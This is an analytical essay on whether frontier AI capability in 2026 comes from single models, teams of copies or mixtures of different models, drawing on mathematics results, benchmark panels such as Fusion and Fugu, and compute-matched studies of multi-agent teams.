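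Developers can sell a team of agents as one model, so a leaderboard score listed for a raw model may be the work of a team. *Towards AGI via Specialized Intelligence*, an essay in favour of modular AI, quotes Sebastian Borgeaud, who led pre-training for Google's Gemini 3, as saying that his team is "not really building a model anymore" but "building a system". Samadi and colleagues note that companies claiming gold-medal performance at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) have often not disclosed their methods. Their own work used public weights and a known method, and it required an explicit scaffold to reach gold.

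Developers sometimes disclose that a score comes from a team of agents. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 as 88.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.9 per cent for Sol Ultra, a mode that uses subagents. If OpenAI had released only the Ultra mode and called it Sol, the 3.1-point difference would have looked like progress in the raw model.

Parallel attempts and subagents usually share the same weights, so hidden teams of them mostly support the view that general AI is arriving as copies of one model rather than as a network of different agents.

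Token counts give a partial check for hidden work, which should normally use more tokens. In Vals AI's tests with Terminus 2, Opus 4.7 used about 1.27 million tokens per task and scored 68.5 per cent. Opus 5.5 used about 270,000 and scored 87.6 per cent, in less than half the time and at a quarter of the cost. Extra parallel attempts are unlikely to explain that gain, unless Anthropic leaves hidden work out of both the token count and the price. Checking Astra's FrontierMath score the same way would require the tokens, time and number of attempts for each problem.

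## How were the hardest research results of 2026 produced?

A benchmark score rarely shows how many agents worked on an answer. Companies have said more about this for the research results they announced in 2026, most of which were in mathematics. Most of these results follow a simple pattern, in which new proofs come from one strong model with little direction, while teams of copies of a model do long jobs that a computer can check. Several of the most important results don't fit this pattern.

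### One model and one prompt

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems. An unreleased model had produced them, almost all as a single agent answering a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so about 9 per cent led to a result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the 372 results fully solve the problem and another 27 per cent solve special cases.

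The results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the whole effort cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

The token estimate also partly tests the claim that one agent did the work. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 1.1 million in three hours. One agent writing continuously could therefore produce the bottom of the range, but the top would require nearly 20 agents in parallel. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results.

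An earlier batch of ten results, which OpenAI announced around the start of August, needed more human work afterwards. An internal version of Astra found the solutions, and people prepared the manuscripts using the same model, which then put the proofs into computer-checkable form. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000, in a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026) read this as the cost of each solution, not of all ten.

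OpenAI's work on First Proof, a set of ten research questions with unpublished answers, suggests newer models need less human steering. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes a "chaotic sprint" in which people prompted the model in ways that broke the challenge's rules. OpenAI believed a simple prompting strategy would be enough with a later model. We would expect this if general AI were arriving as one model, but a team of copies would also need less steering if each copy were better.

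### Teams that formalise known proofs

Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents formalised it, writing a version in Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents proved 29,511 intermediate theorems in about 11 days. People occasionally commented on priorities, but they contributed none of the mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was a single line stating the theorem to be proved.

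Anthropic says that dozens of agents took part, using about 6 billion output tokens from one general-purpose model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Even with many copies of a capable model, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated one another's work. The agents succeeded when they used Prove2Me, a Columbia University group's platform that keeps a shared graph of which statements depend on which.

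Anthropic later repeated the job with 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that they finished in 28.7 hours with a third of the tokens, and that their proof was a seventh as long. The agents had general tools such as a shared database, but no Prove2Me and no researcher steering them. However, Anthropic gave them much more to start with than the first team had: 59 intermediate milestones, the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas (smaller theorems used to prove larger ones) that the first team had already proved. The milestones replaced some of the planning that the first team had done through Prove2Me, so the rerun doesn't show that the newer model could have managed without that help.

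The two runs also show that the number of agents is a poor measure of output. The second run had more than ten times as many agents as the first but wrote only about three times as fast, averaging about 19,400 tokens a second compared with about 6,300. Agents can spend much of a run waiting for Lean to compile or for someone to give them a task. The rest of the second run's ninefold saving in time came from needing fewer tokens.

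Axiom Math, an AI company, took on a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof across roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says its engineers and mathematicians directed swarms of dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, name 31 human contributors and show the blueprint they gave the agents. The blueprint had 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report. People therefore seem to have done more of the planning than in the first Fermat run.

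Formalisation doesn't always need a large team. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalise Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### Why formal proofs are easy to divide

Suppose an agent gets each of the 29,511 theorems in the Fermat proof right 99.9 per cent of the time. If nobody checks the work and errors are independent, the chance that every theorem is right is

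0.999^29,511 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹³

or less than one in a trillion. With Lean, an agent whose proof fails can try again. Even if only one attempt in ten succeeded, the project would need about 295,000 attempts, and many agents could share them. Lean checks each theorem separately, so one agent's mistake doesn't spread to the others.

Agents can also prove things out of order. One agent can prove that C follows from A and B while two others work on A and B, because it needs only the statements of A and B. A formal statement also contains nearly everything the next agent needs, so handovers lose much less context than they would in, say, a legal negotiation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly says that agents in general work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have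 to deal with each other as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

Lean can't determine whether an unproved statement is true, and an agent that derives a result from a false statement has wasted its time. In the first Fermat run, other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. They also corrected the plan. For example, one agent estimated that a lemma would take days, but another noticed that the proof relied on a theorem the project expected to take months.

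Dependencies also limit the gain from parallel work. Before Axiom finished, a team led from Tsinghua University had used FormaTheoria to formalise four theorems from the same classification. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the network behind one of them had 30,298 statements, and that its longest chain of dependent statements was 458 long. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for the ones it depended on, parallel work could be at most about 66 times as fast as working through them one at a time, but the measured speed-up was 4.2 times.

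All this depends on somebody already knowing how the proof goes. The first Fermat team followed a published account of Wiles's argument, and Axiom's agents had the literature on the classification. With an open problem, nobody can assign the lemmas, because nobody yet knows which ones the proof will need. This may be why single agents produced so many of the new proofs while teams did the formalising. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem himself, said we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's version. It matters for what it shows about formalisation.

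### Discoveries that needed more than one prompt

The year's most famous discovery doesn't fit the pattern. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he released about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no paper. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Quanta Magazine contrasted OpenAI's single prompts with Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

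Many agents probably wrote the Lean code, regardless of who had the main ideas. The first Fermat run used about 460 output tokens per line. At that rate, 17 million lines would require about 7.8 billion tokens, which would take one agent two and a half years at 100 tokens a second. The Fermat rerun used more tokens per line, so an estimate based on it would be even longer.

Discovery and checking may not have been separate stages, either. Anthropic says Claude has formalised many of its recent results while still working out the proofs, and that it appears to use the partial formal proofs to test its hypotheses. If so, formal checking can help agents divide the work of making a discovery, as well as work on a known proof.

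OpenAI's most important result in October was also an exception. Its model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford called the proof the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far, "by quite a margin". OpenAI said the proof did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it took far more than three hours of computing. They add that OpenAI had previously used swarms of 10,000 agents. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and the newsletter that Williams writes for put the cost in the millions.

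Axiom's project began as checking, but while formalising the classification, the system found a faulty step in a published argument for one of the main theorems. Filling the gap required a new theorem, which 虎嗅网 says came from work with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification. Willison notes that Anthropic's discovery of weaknesses in cryptography cost $100,000 in tokens, and that the prompts included a reminder that the researchers were not looking for "low hanging fruit".

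In biology, Anthropic said in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. A database is easy to divide among agents, although no program can certify that a find is important. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes did. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that month that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested.

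These cases suggest that the difficulty of a problem matters more than whether the work is discovery or checking. One cheap run solved many open problems, but the most prominent discoveries took experts, large budgets or both. This is slight evidence against the simplest version of the monolithic path, but it isn't evidence for a patchwork, because the known additions were people and computing power rather than other models.

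| Result | System | Agents | Same weights? | Human role | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October results, except quasi-Riemann | Unreleased OpenAI model | Almost always one per problem | Yes | Set about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each | About 3 hours of computing per result | Very roughly $100–$1,000 per result |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Unreleased OpenAI model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
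| Riemann hypothesis | Claude | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | A number theorist guided the work | Months | Not disclosed |
| Fermat, first run | Anthropic research model with Prove2Me | Dozens | Yes | Occasional comments on priorities | 11 days | Not disclosed; about 6 billion output tokens |
| Fermat, rerun | Early Fable 5.2 with general tools | 1,000 | Yes | Supplied milestones and 47 lemmas, then no steering | 28.7 hours | Not disclosed; about 2 billion output tokens |
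| Finite simple groups | AxiomProver | Dozens | Not disclosed | Staff wrote a blueprint and directed the agents | 24 days | Not disclosed |
| CRISPR-like enzymes | Claude | About 950 | Not disclosed | Disputed | 21 hours | Not disclosed |

### Undisclosed methods and unreported failures

None of these results is known to have come from a team of different models. This is limited evidence against the collective path, because OpenAI and Anthropic have reason to use their own models whichever path general AI takes. A company without a leading general model would have more reason to mix several. Axiom calls its prover a "multi-agent ensemble", but that could mean different models or many copies of one.

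Secrecy makes it even harder to tell a single model from many copies of it. Alpöge might have worked with one long-running agent or with hundreds, and he might have supplied the decisive ideas himself. A forecaster who counts the Riemann proof as a success for a single model, or for a team, is mostly guessing. The Fermat runs are much more useful because Anthropic disclosed the approximate number of agents, the number of tokens and the help people gave.

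The sample is also biased, since companies choose what to announce. Willison pointed out that OpenAI presented its ten results without saying how many other problems it had tried. According to a secondhand rumour repeated by theHigherGeometer (2026), the number was about 500, which would mean a success rate of 2 per cent. OpenAI did give the total in October. Anthropic reported that its early attempts on Fermat had failed, but if another company's team of different models spent a month on an open problem and made no progress, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

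OpenAI's October model produced no reported result on about 3,600 problems, and these could be more informative than its successes. OpenAI could retest a random sample of them with a much larger budget, giving the same total to one agent, a team of copies of that agent and a team of different models. If only the mixed team solved a substantial number, that would be much better evidence for the collective path than any result announced in 2026.

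## Do mixtures of different models beat the best single model?

Mixtures of different models beat the best single model in some tests, usually by a few points. In June 2026, OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models through one interface, tested both mixtures and a team of copies of one model. Comparing the two helps show how much of the gain comes from differences between the models.

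### OpenRouter's Fusion

*Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* (Thomas) describes Fusion, OpenRouter's tool for combining models. Fusion sends a request to a panel of models in parallel, and each can search the web. A judge model reads their answers and notes where they agree, where they contradict each other, which insights appear in only one answer, and what they all missed. A model then uses this analysis to write a new answer. Fusion often takes two to three times as long as an ordinary request.

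OpenRouter tested Fusion on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks from the search company Perplexity AI in fields such as law, medicine and finance. An AI grader marks each report against about 39 weighted criteria and takes off points for errors. The panel models' web searches returned the grading rubric, so OpenRouter blocked the sites hosting it before producing the published results. Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer for every panel.

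| Panel | Best member alone | Panel | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPT-5.5 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 3.7 |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0 | 68.3 | 8.3 |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 60.0 | 67.6 | 7.6 |
| Opus 4.8 twice | 58.8 | 65.5 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.3 | 64.7 | 4.4 |

The panel of cheap models came within a point of Fable 5 at about half the cost, although it relied on the more expensive Opus to write the answer.

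Opus scored 58.8 alone and 65.5 when Fusion combined two of its own answers. Replacing one copy with GPT-5.5 added 2.1 points, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro added another 0.7. So 6.7 of the 9.5 points gained, or about 70 per cent, came without mixing models. The other 2.8 points may not all be due to diversity, because GPT-5.5 alone scored 1.2 points higher than Opus alone, and the panel with Gemini had three answers to work from instead of two. A panel of three Opus copies would have helped to separate these effects.

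The test has other limits. Fable's content filters blocked seven tasks, so its scores cover only 93. Two copies of Opus scored 0.2 points higher than Fable, but if they averaged more than about 68 on the seven tasks Fable missed, they did worse than Fable on the other 93. OpenRouter also didn't give any single model as large a budget as a panel. Thomas suspects that Opus would have scored higher alone if it could have used its tools more, so a longer run by one copy might have produced some of the gain from adding a second. DRACO has no long tasks, which Thomas says are Fable's strength. OpenRouter also sells the product it was testing.

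TrustedRouter, which also sells access to models, repeated the test within a week and published its code and transcripts. In TrustedRouter's *New SOTA* (2026), a panel of five models from different companies scored 70.6 when Opus wrote the final answer, while the best single model on the panel, GPT-5.5, scored 63.0. This supports OpenRouter's main finding. But when GPT-5.5 wrote the final answer from the same five reports, the panel scored only 62.2, slightly below GPT-5.5 alone. TrustedRouter's cheap panel also scored just below GPT-5.5, at 62.6, whereas OpenRouter's cheap panel had beaten GPT-5.5 by 4.7 points. Because TrustedRouter graded each answer only once and published no score for a panel of five Opus copies, its results don't show how much the mixture matters, though they do show that the choice of writer matters a great deal.

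### Trask's prediction

Andrew Trask, who joined DeepMind's language-modelling team in 2017, thought OpenRouter's result marked a permanent change. In *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again*, he argues that the most capable system will now always be a weighted combination of models from many companies.

His main reason is that different models make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out when someone combines their answers. He recalls that combining models improved scores so reliably that machine-learning conferences banned it from competitions for record results. He also describes a "Hydra effect", in which the network can add any stronger model a company releases and become stronger still, much as the early internet gained from every new mainframe. He expects the network to be cheaper too, since it can send each question only to the models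 suited to its subject.

The Hydra effect would make it very hard for a single company to catch up. But the effect depends on how independent the models' mistakes are, and on whether the network can detect when its newest model is right and the others are wrong.

### How much averaging can help

Suppose n models each estimate a number, such as next year's wheat harvest. Each model's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely its errors spread, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, the errors are unrelated. If it is 1, all the models make the same error. The variance of the average estimate's error is

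variance = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If each model's error has variance σ² and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, each error can be split into a part that all the models share, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging n models divides the variance of the separate parts by n but leaves the shared part unchanged. With ρ = 0.6 and five models, the variance is σ²(0.6 + 0.4/5) = 0.68σ², compared with 0.2σ² for independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot bring it below 0.6σ².

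Researchers have measured correlations near or above this level. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different small models making rough estimates of quantities. At that correlation, averaging 30 answers is equivalent to averaging 1.65 independent ones. Repeated answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, which by the same formula makes 30 of them equivalent to 1.10. Using different models was therefore better than using copies, but after the first few, extra models would have added very little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

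Newer models also fail together, more on some tasks than others. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested up to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Correlations between their failures averaged 0.53 on mathematics, 0.27 on programming and 0.25 on multiple-choice science questions. These correlations are based on whether answers were right or wrong rather than on the sizes of numerical errors, so they can't be compared directly with the other two.

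Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. On a mixed set of easier questions, Chen found a correlation of 0.53 within a company's family of models and 0.46 between families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims, both would accept 4 per cent if their errors were independent, 8.2 per cent with a correlation of 0.26, and 9.8 per cent with a correlation of 0.36. Using one method of reading judgements from a model's internal activity, they found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by about 0.10, but measured joint acceptance fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, joint acceptance rose slightly.

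### Voting, choosing and rewriting

Many questions have no sensible average answer, so a system has to choose among its members' answers or write a new one. Voting is simple, but several weak models can outvote a strong one. Chen tested all 455 possible trios from a set of 15 models. On average, a majority vote scored 10 percentage points below the trio's best member on a hard set of questions and 2 points below on an easier one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model alone. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions. The models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, so counting votes couldn't reveal which model to trust.

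Trask says a combination needs good weights, and these votes had none. But it is hard to know which model to trust on each question. On Chen's easier set, a perfect chooser would have beaten the best single model by 4.4 points. Chen tried four programs that chose a model from the question's wording, and the best captured only 9 per cent of that gain, which could have been chance. Another, a language model that saw a summary of every model's strengths, sent every question to the model that was best overall.

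A vote or router can only pick from the models' answers, so even a perfect one fails when every model is wrong. This happened on 5.2 per cent of Chen's mathematics problems, which capped their accuracy at 94.8 per cent. The cap doesn't apply to Fusion, because it writes a new answer and could combine the correct parts of several flawed ones.

Mixtures look better when their members are about equally good. Chen compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best of those models. On a hard multiple-choice test, the mixture won by an average of 2.7 points and came out ahead in all 60 of Chen's splits of the questions. Its 2.0-point advantage on mathematics may have been noise. Both differences are similar to the 2.1 points that GPT-5.5 added to a panel of Opus copies on DRACO, although DRACO scores measure something else.

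Choosing models for diversity can also help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models produce text by measuring how well a compression program could shrink pairs of their responses together. Groups of five chosen for diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups. That comparison is between mixtures, not with the best single model. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) compared a combination with the best single configuration, and the combination did better on all four measures. None of its models was among the year's strongest, so the result is weak evidence about whether the most capable AI is a single model or a mixture.

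Writing a new answer from several old ones can lose good ideas. Azhar and Warren (2026), in *Why one AI is better than four*, report that blending several models' answers kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model. They compare this to an Anthropic experiment in which four agents had to make a decision together. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, while only one or a few agents had the facts that pointed to the right one. Groups from most model families chose correctly in 17 to 36 per cent of runs, but a single agent with all the evidence almost always did. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, so the weakness isn't universal.

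Fusion's judge specifically checks for insights found in only one model's answer, so some of them may survive the merge. DRACO may also favor blending more than most benchmarks do, because it scores reports against a long list of criteria and merging two reports is a good way to meet more of them. On a problem that depends on one unusual idea, a blend could easily do worse than the model that produced the idea.

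### Sakana's Fugu

The best-documented mixed system of 2026 is Fugu, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* describes it as a language model trained to call other models, including copies of itself. Users see only one model, and Fugu answers easy requests alone. For harder ones, according to the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), it selects which models to use, assigns each a role and determines how to check or combine their work.

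Sakana AI reports that the April trial version of Fugu Ultra, the stronger variant, beat the best of three underlying models by only 0.7 to 0.8 points on each of three benchmarks. The June release did better. The Decoder lists its scores on 11 benchmarks beside those of Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all of which Fugu Ultra could call. Fugu Ultra beat all three on seven benchmarks, tied for first on one and lost to at least one of them on three. On average, it scored about 4 points higher than either Opus or GPT-5.5.

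Much of that lead could have come from choosing the right model for each type of task. A user who picked the best of the three for each benchmark would have come within 1.5 points of Fugu Ultra on average. That gap is a better measure of what Fugu Ultra gained by combining the models. Its largest leads, of about 4 to 5 points, were on programming tests, where a model can run code to check another model's work. Sakana took the other models' scores from their developers, and the comparison doesn't control for spending.

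Fable 5 alone outscored Fugu Ultra on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, by 80.0 to 73.7. *Fable平替登顶真相* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, says that Fugu couldn't call Fable, which Anthropic had withdrawn worldwide on 12 June because of US export controls. According to the report's headline, Fugu used Opus rather than beating it.

### Who has held the frontier since June

Two later single models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5, beat Fugu Ultra's 82.1 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 using a plain scaffold. It is less clear whether later single models also beat the DRACO panels, because nobody seems to have published scores for the single models of late 2026 under the same conditions. A score from another tester wouldn't settle this, since changing the AI grader can move DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points.

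Broader rankings are mixed. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law. It was the best of the models tested, but a mixture that includes it might still do better. GitHub's Copilot Fusion, which is a mixture, took the lead on Terminal-Bench 4.1 in November.

Trask could reply that any new single model can join the mixture and restore the mixture's lead. To try to do this, Sakana AI says it updates Fugu's pool of models and retrains the coordinator as new models appear, and *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) announced a new version in September. But a new model that is better at nearly everything could make the older ones unnecessary. The mixture would then gain little from their answers and might use them in place of the new model's better ones. A tester could check whether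 the older models still help by running the mixture with and without them after each major release.

The companies that train the leading models also have ways to respond. OpenRouter's best panel depended on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that Trask expected to fall behind. Either company could run several copies of its own model and combine the answers, which is how Opus got most of its gain. A reader of Trask's post pointed out that the companies could also forbid customers from combining their models with others. Fable's withdrawal in June showed that a mixture can lose access to a model overnight.

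Companies can also keep a model to themselves. OpenAI had not released the model behind its October mathematics results, so no outsider could have added it to a panel. If the first general AI is a single model inside a company, Trask's network could include it only after general AI had arrived.

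## Do teams of agents beat one agent given the same budget?

When testers let a single agent use as much computing as a team, most of the team's advantage disappears. In a June 2025 account of its own multi-agent research system, Anthropic attributed much of the apparent benefit of teams to increased computing, according to Tran and Kiela. Most comparisons have the same problem of unequal computing, because a team makes many calls to a model where a single agent may make only one.

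### Separating teamwork from spending

In November 2026, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi published PACE, a framework for comparing teams with single agents that mostly consists of tracking the resources each system uses. A tester records six resources for both systems: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools such as a compiler. Matching all six is rarely possible, so the tester declares beforehand which ones will match.

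PACE sorts single-agent baselines into four categories. Category A is one run of the model. Category B is several independent attempts, usually combined by majority vote. In category C, the team and the single agent have the same limit on some resource, such as reasoning tokens or dollars. In category D, the tester measures accuracy at many budgets and compares the team with the single agent at the same budget.

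A team and a single agent can be usefully compared even if their budgets aren't exactly equal. If the team beats an agent that spent at least as much, a larger budget can't explain the gain over that agent. If the team fails to beat an agent that spent no more than it did, the team has no advantage at equal budget.

A raw gain over a single run then splits into two parts:

p_team − p_one = [p_team − f(B)] + [f(B) − p_one]

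Here p_team is the team's accuracy, p_one is the accuracy of a single run, and f(B) is the best accuracy that agents can reach on the team's budget B without reading each other's work. The coordination effect is p_team − f(B), and the compute effect is f(B) − p_one.

Nobody can measure f(B) exactly, so testers use the best baseline they have. In Choi and colleagues' comparison of debating with voting, a vote over the five debaters' opening answers can stand in for f(B). The debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single run. By that measure, the extra compute added 7.6 points and coordination subtracted 3.1 (both calculated from unrounded scores). The comparison still favors the debate, because the vote used only the opening round and therefore less compute.

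How large should the vote have been to cost the same? For K agents and T rounds, the equivalent number of single attempts is

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. The term KT counts the calls. The other term counts the messages, since in every round after the opening one, each of K agents reads K − 1 messages. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, there are ten calls and 20 messages worth half an attempt each, so k = 10 + 10 = 20. A fair opponent for that debate is a vote among 20 answers, not five.

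A third round raises the figure to 35, or to 52.5 if every agent rereads all the earlier messages. Under a fixed budget, these tokens leave fewer for the agents' own reasoning. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) aims to calculate this trade-off.

### Results at equal budgets

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied PACE to nine published studies covering 516 team configurations. On average, teams scored 3.2 points below a single run and 4.2 points below baselines that took several samples or had a matched budget. Within the second group, the deficit was 5.1 points against baselines that took several samples but only 1.2 points against those matched on a resource.

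These averages probably make teams look worse than they are, because six of the nine studies are sceptical audits and one study supplies 180 of the configurations. Without that study, the 4.2-point deficit falls to 2.9. A more useful comparison is the 123 cases where a team beat a single run and the study also reported a sampled baseline. In 53 of them, the team did not beat the sampled baseline, although only 15 of those 53 teams had led the single run by clearly more than noise.

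In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, one of the nine studies, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that gains from teamwork levelled off once a single agent scored about 45 per cent.

Tran and Kiela tested five team designs in April 2026 with four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions that require several linked facts. Every system had the same limit on thinking tokens. Averaged over all models and both sets of questions, the scores in per cent were:

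| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Best team design | Team's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | +8.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | −1.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | −3.0 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | −1.8 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.3 | −0.3 |

The teams led only at 100 tokens, where models barely reason. Above 1,000 tokens the single agent's lead shrank steadily, so the results are better evidence that teams don't help than that they do harm. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10,000 tokens, the best team design scored about 3 points higher than the single agent on both sets of questions, though that could be noise. The token limit was also only a maximum, and the teams used more of it than the single agent did. In one breakdown for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a team whose agents worked in sequence wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent.

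Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) found the opposite a month later in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Their best system was a mixture of agents, in which several copies of the model answer in parallel, further layers of copies read those answers and write improved ones, and one last copy gives the answer. It scored 71.4 per cent, compared with 70.0 for debate, 68.7 for a majority vote and 64.3 for a single run. Majority voting stopped improving at about ten samples, so a larger budget would not have raised its score.

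This is the best evidence that agents can gain from reading each other's work even when they all have the same information, but it isn't very strong. The researchers compared many configurations on the same questions, and 71.4 is the highest score. A score near 71 per cent on 1,000 questions also has a margin of error of almost 3 points. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tried a mixture of agents on MMLU-Pro, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and fewer layers, and it scored 7.2 points below voting with the same token budget. That may be because a weak model can't merge several answers well.

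*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found no clear difference between a team with three roles and a single agent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. When both made the same number of model calls, the team finished 1.5 points ahead, which is well within the noise on 134 tasks. When the team could use two to three times as much computing as the single agent, both completed 73.9 per cent of the tasks.

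### When talking can add information

Suppose five agents read the same contract and discuss whether it allows early termination. As in Tran and Kiela's theorem, the discussion can't give an ideal reader any information that isn't in the contract. It may still help real models notice a clause they missed, but another independent attempt may do the same. Only a test with equal token budgets can show which works better.

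Discussion can also make errors harder to spot. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran debates among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the debaters ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4 per cent of questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five independent answers. A user who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would accept more wrong answers from the debate, even though it was about as accurate as a vote with the same budget.

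The argument changes if each agent has evidence that the others lack. Write Y for the answer, X_shared for what everyone reads and X₁, …, X_K for the agents' private evidence. Messages can add information only if

I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X_shared) > 0

meaning that the private evidence, taken together, reduces uncertainty about the answer beyond what the shared text already does. This makes a gain possible, but the agents still have to mention what they know and understand what they hear.

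Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle that psychologists call a hidden profile. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. They all saw the same four clues favouring the wrong candidate, but each saw only two of the six clues favouring the right one. Most opening answers named the wrong candidate. When the agents debated, they chose the right candidate 18.2 per cent of the time. A vote among 30 answers, on nearly the same budget, did so only 1.0 per cent of the time.

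The team did much better by talking than by voting, but still worse than random guessing, which would be right 25 per cent of the time. Every agent mentioned all its private clues in only 6 per cent of the puzzles. Replacing the debaters' messages with messages about other puzzles raised accuracy to 24.8 per cent, perhaps because the irrelevant messages didn't reinforce the wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B is small and old, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 did far better on a similar task.

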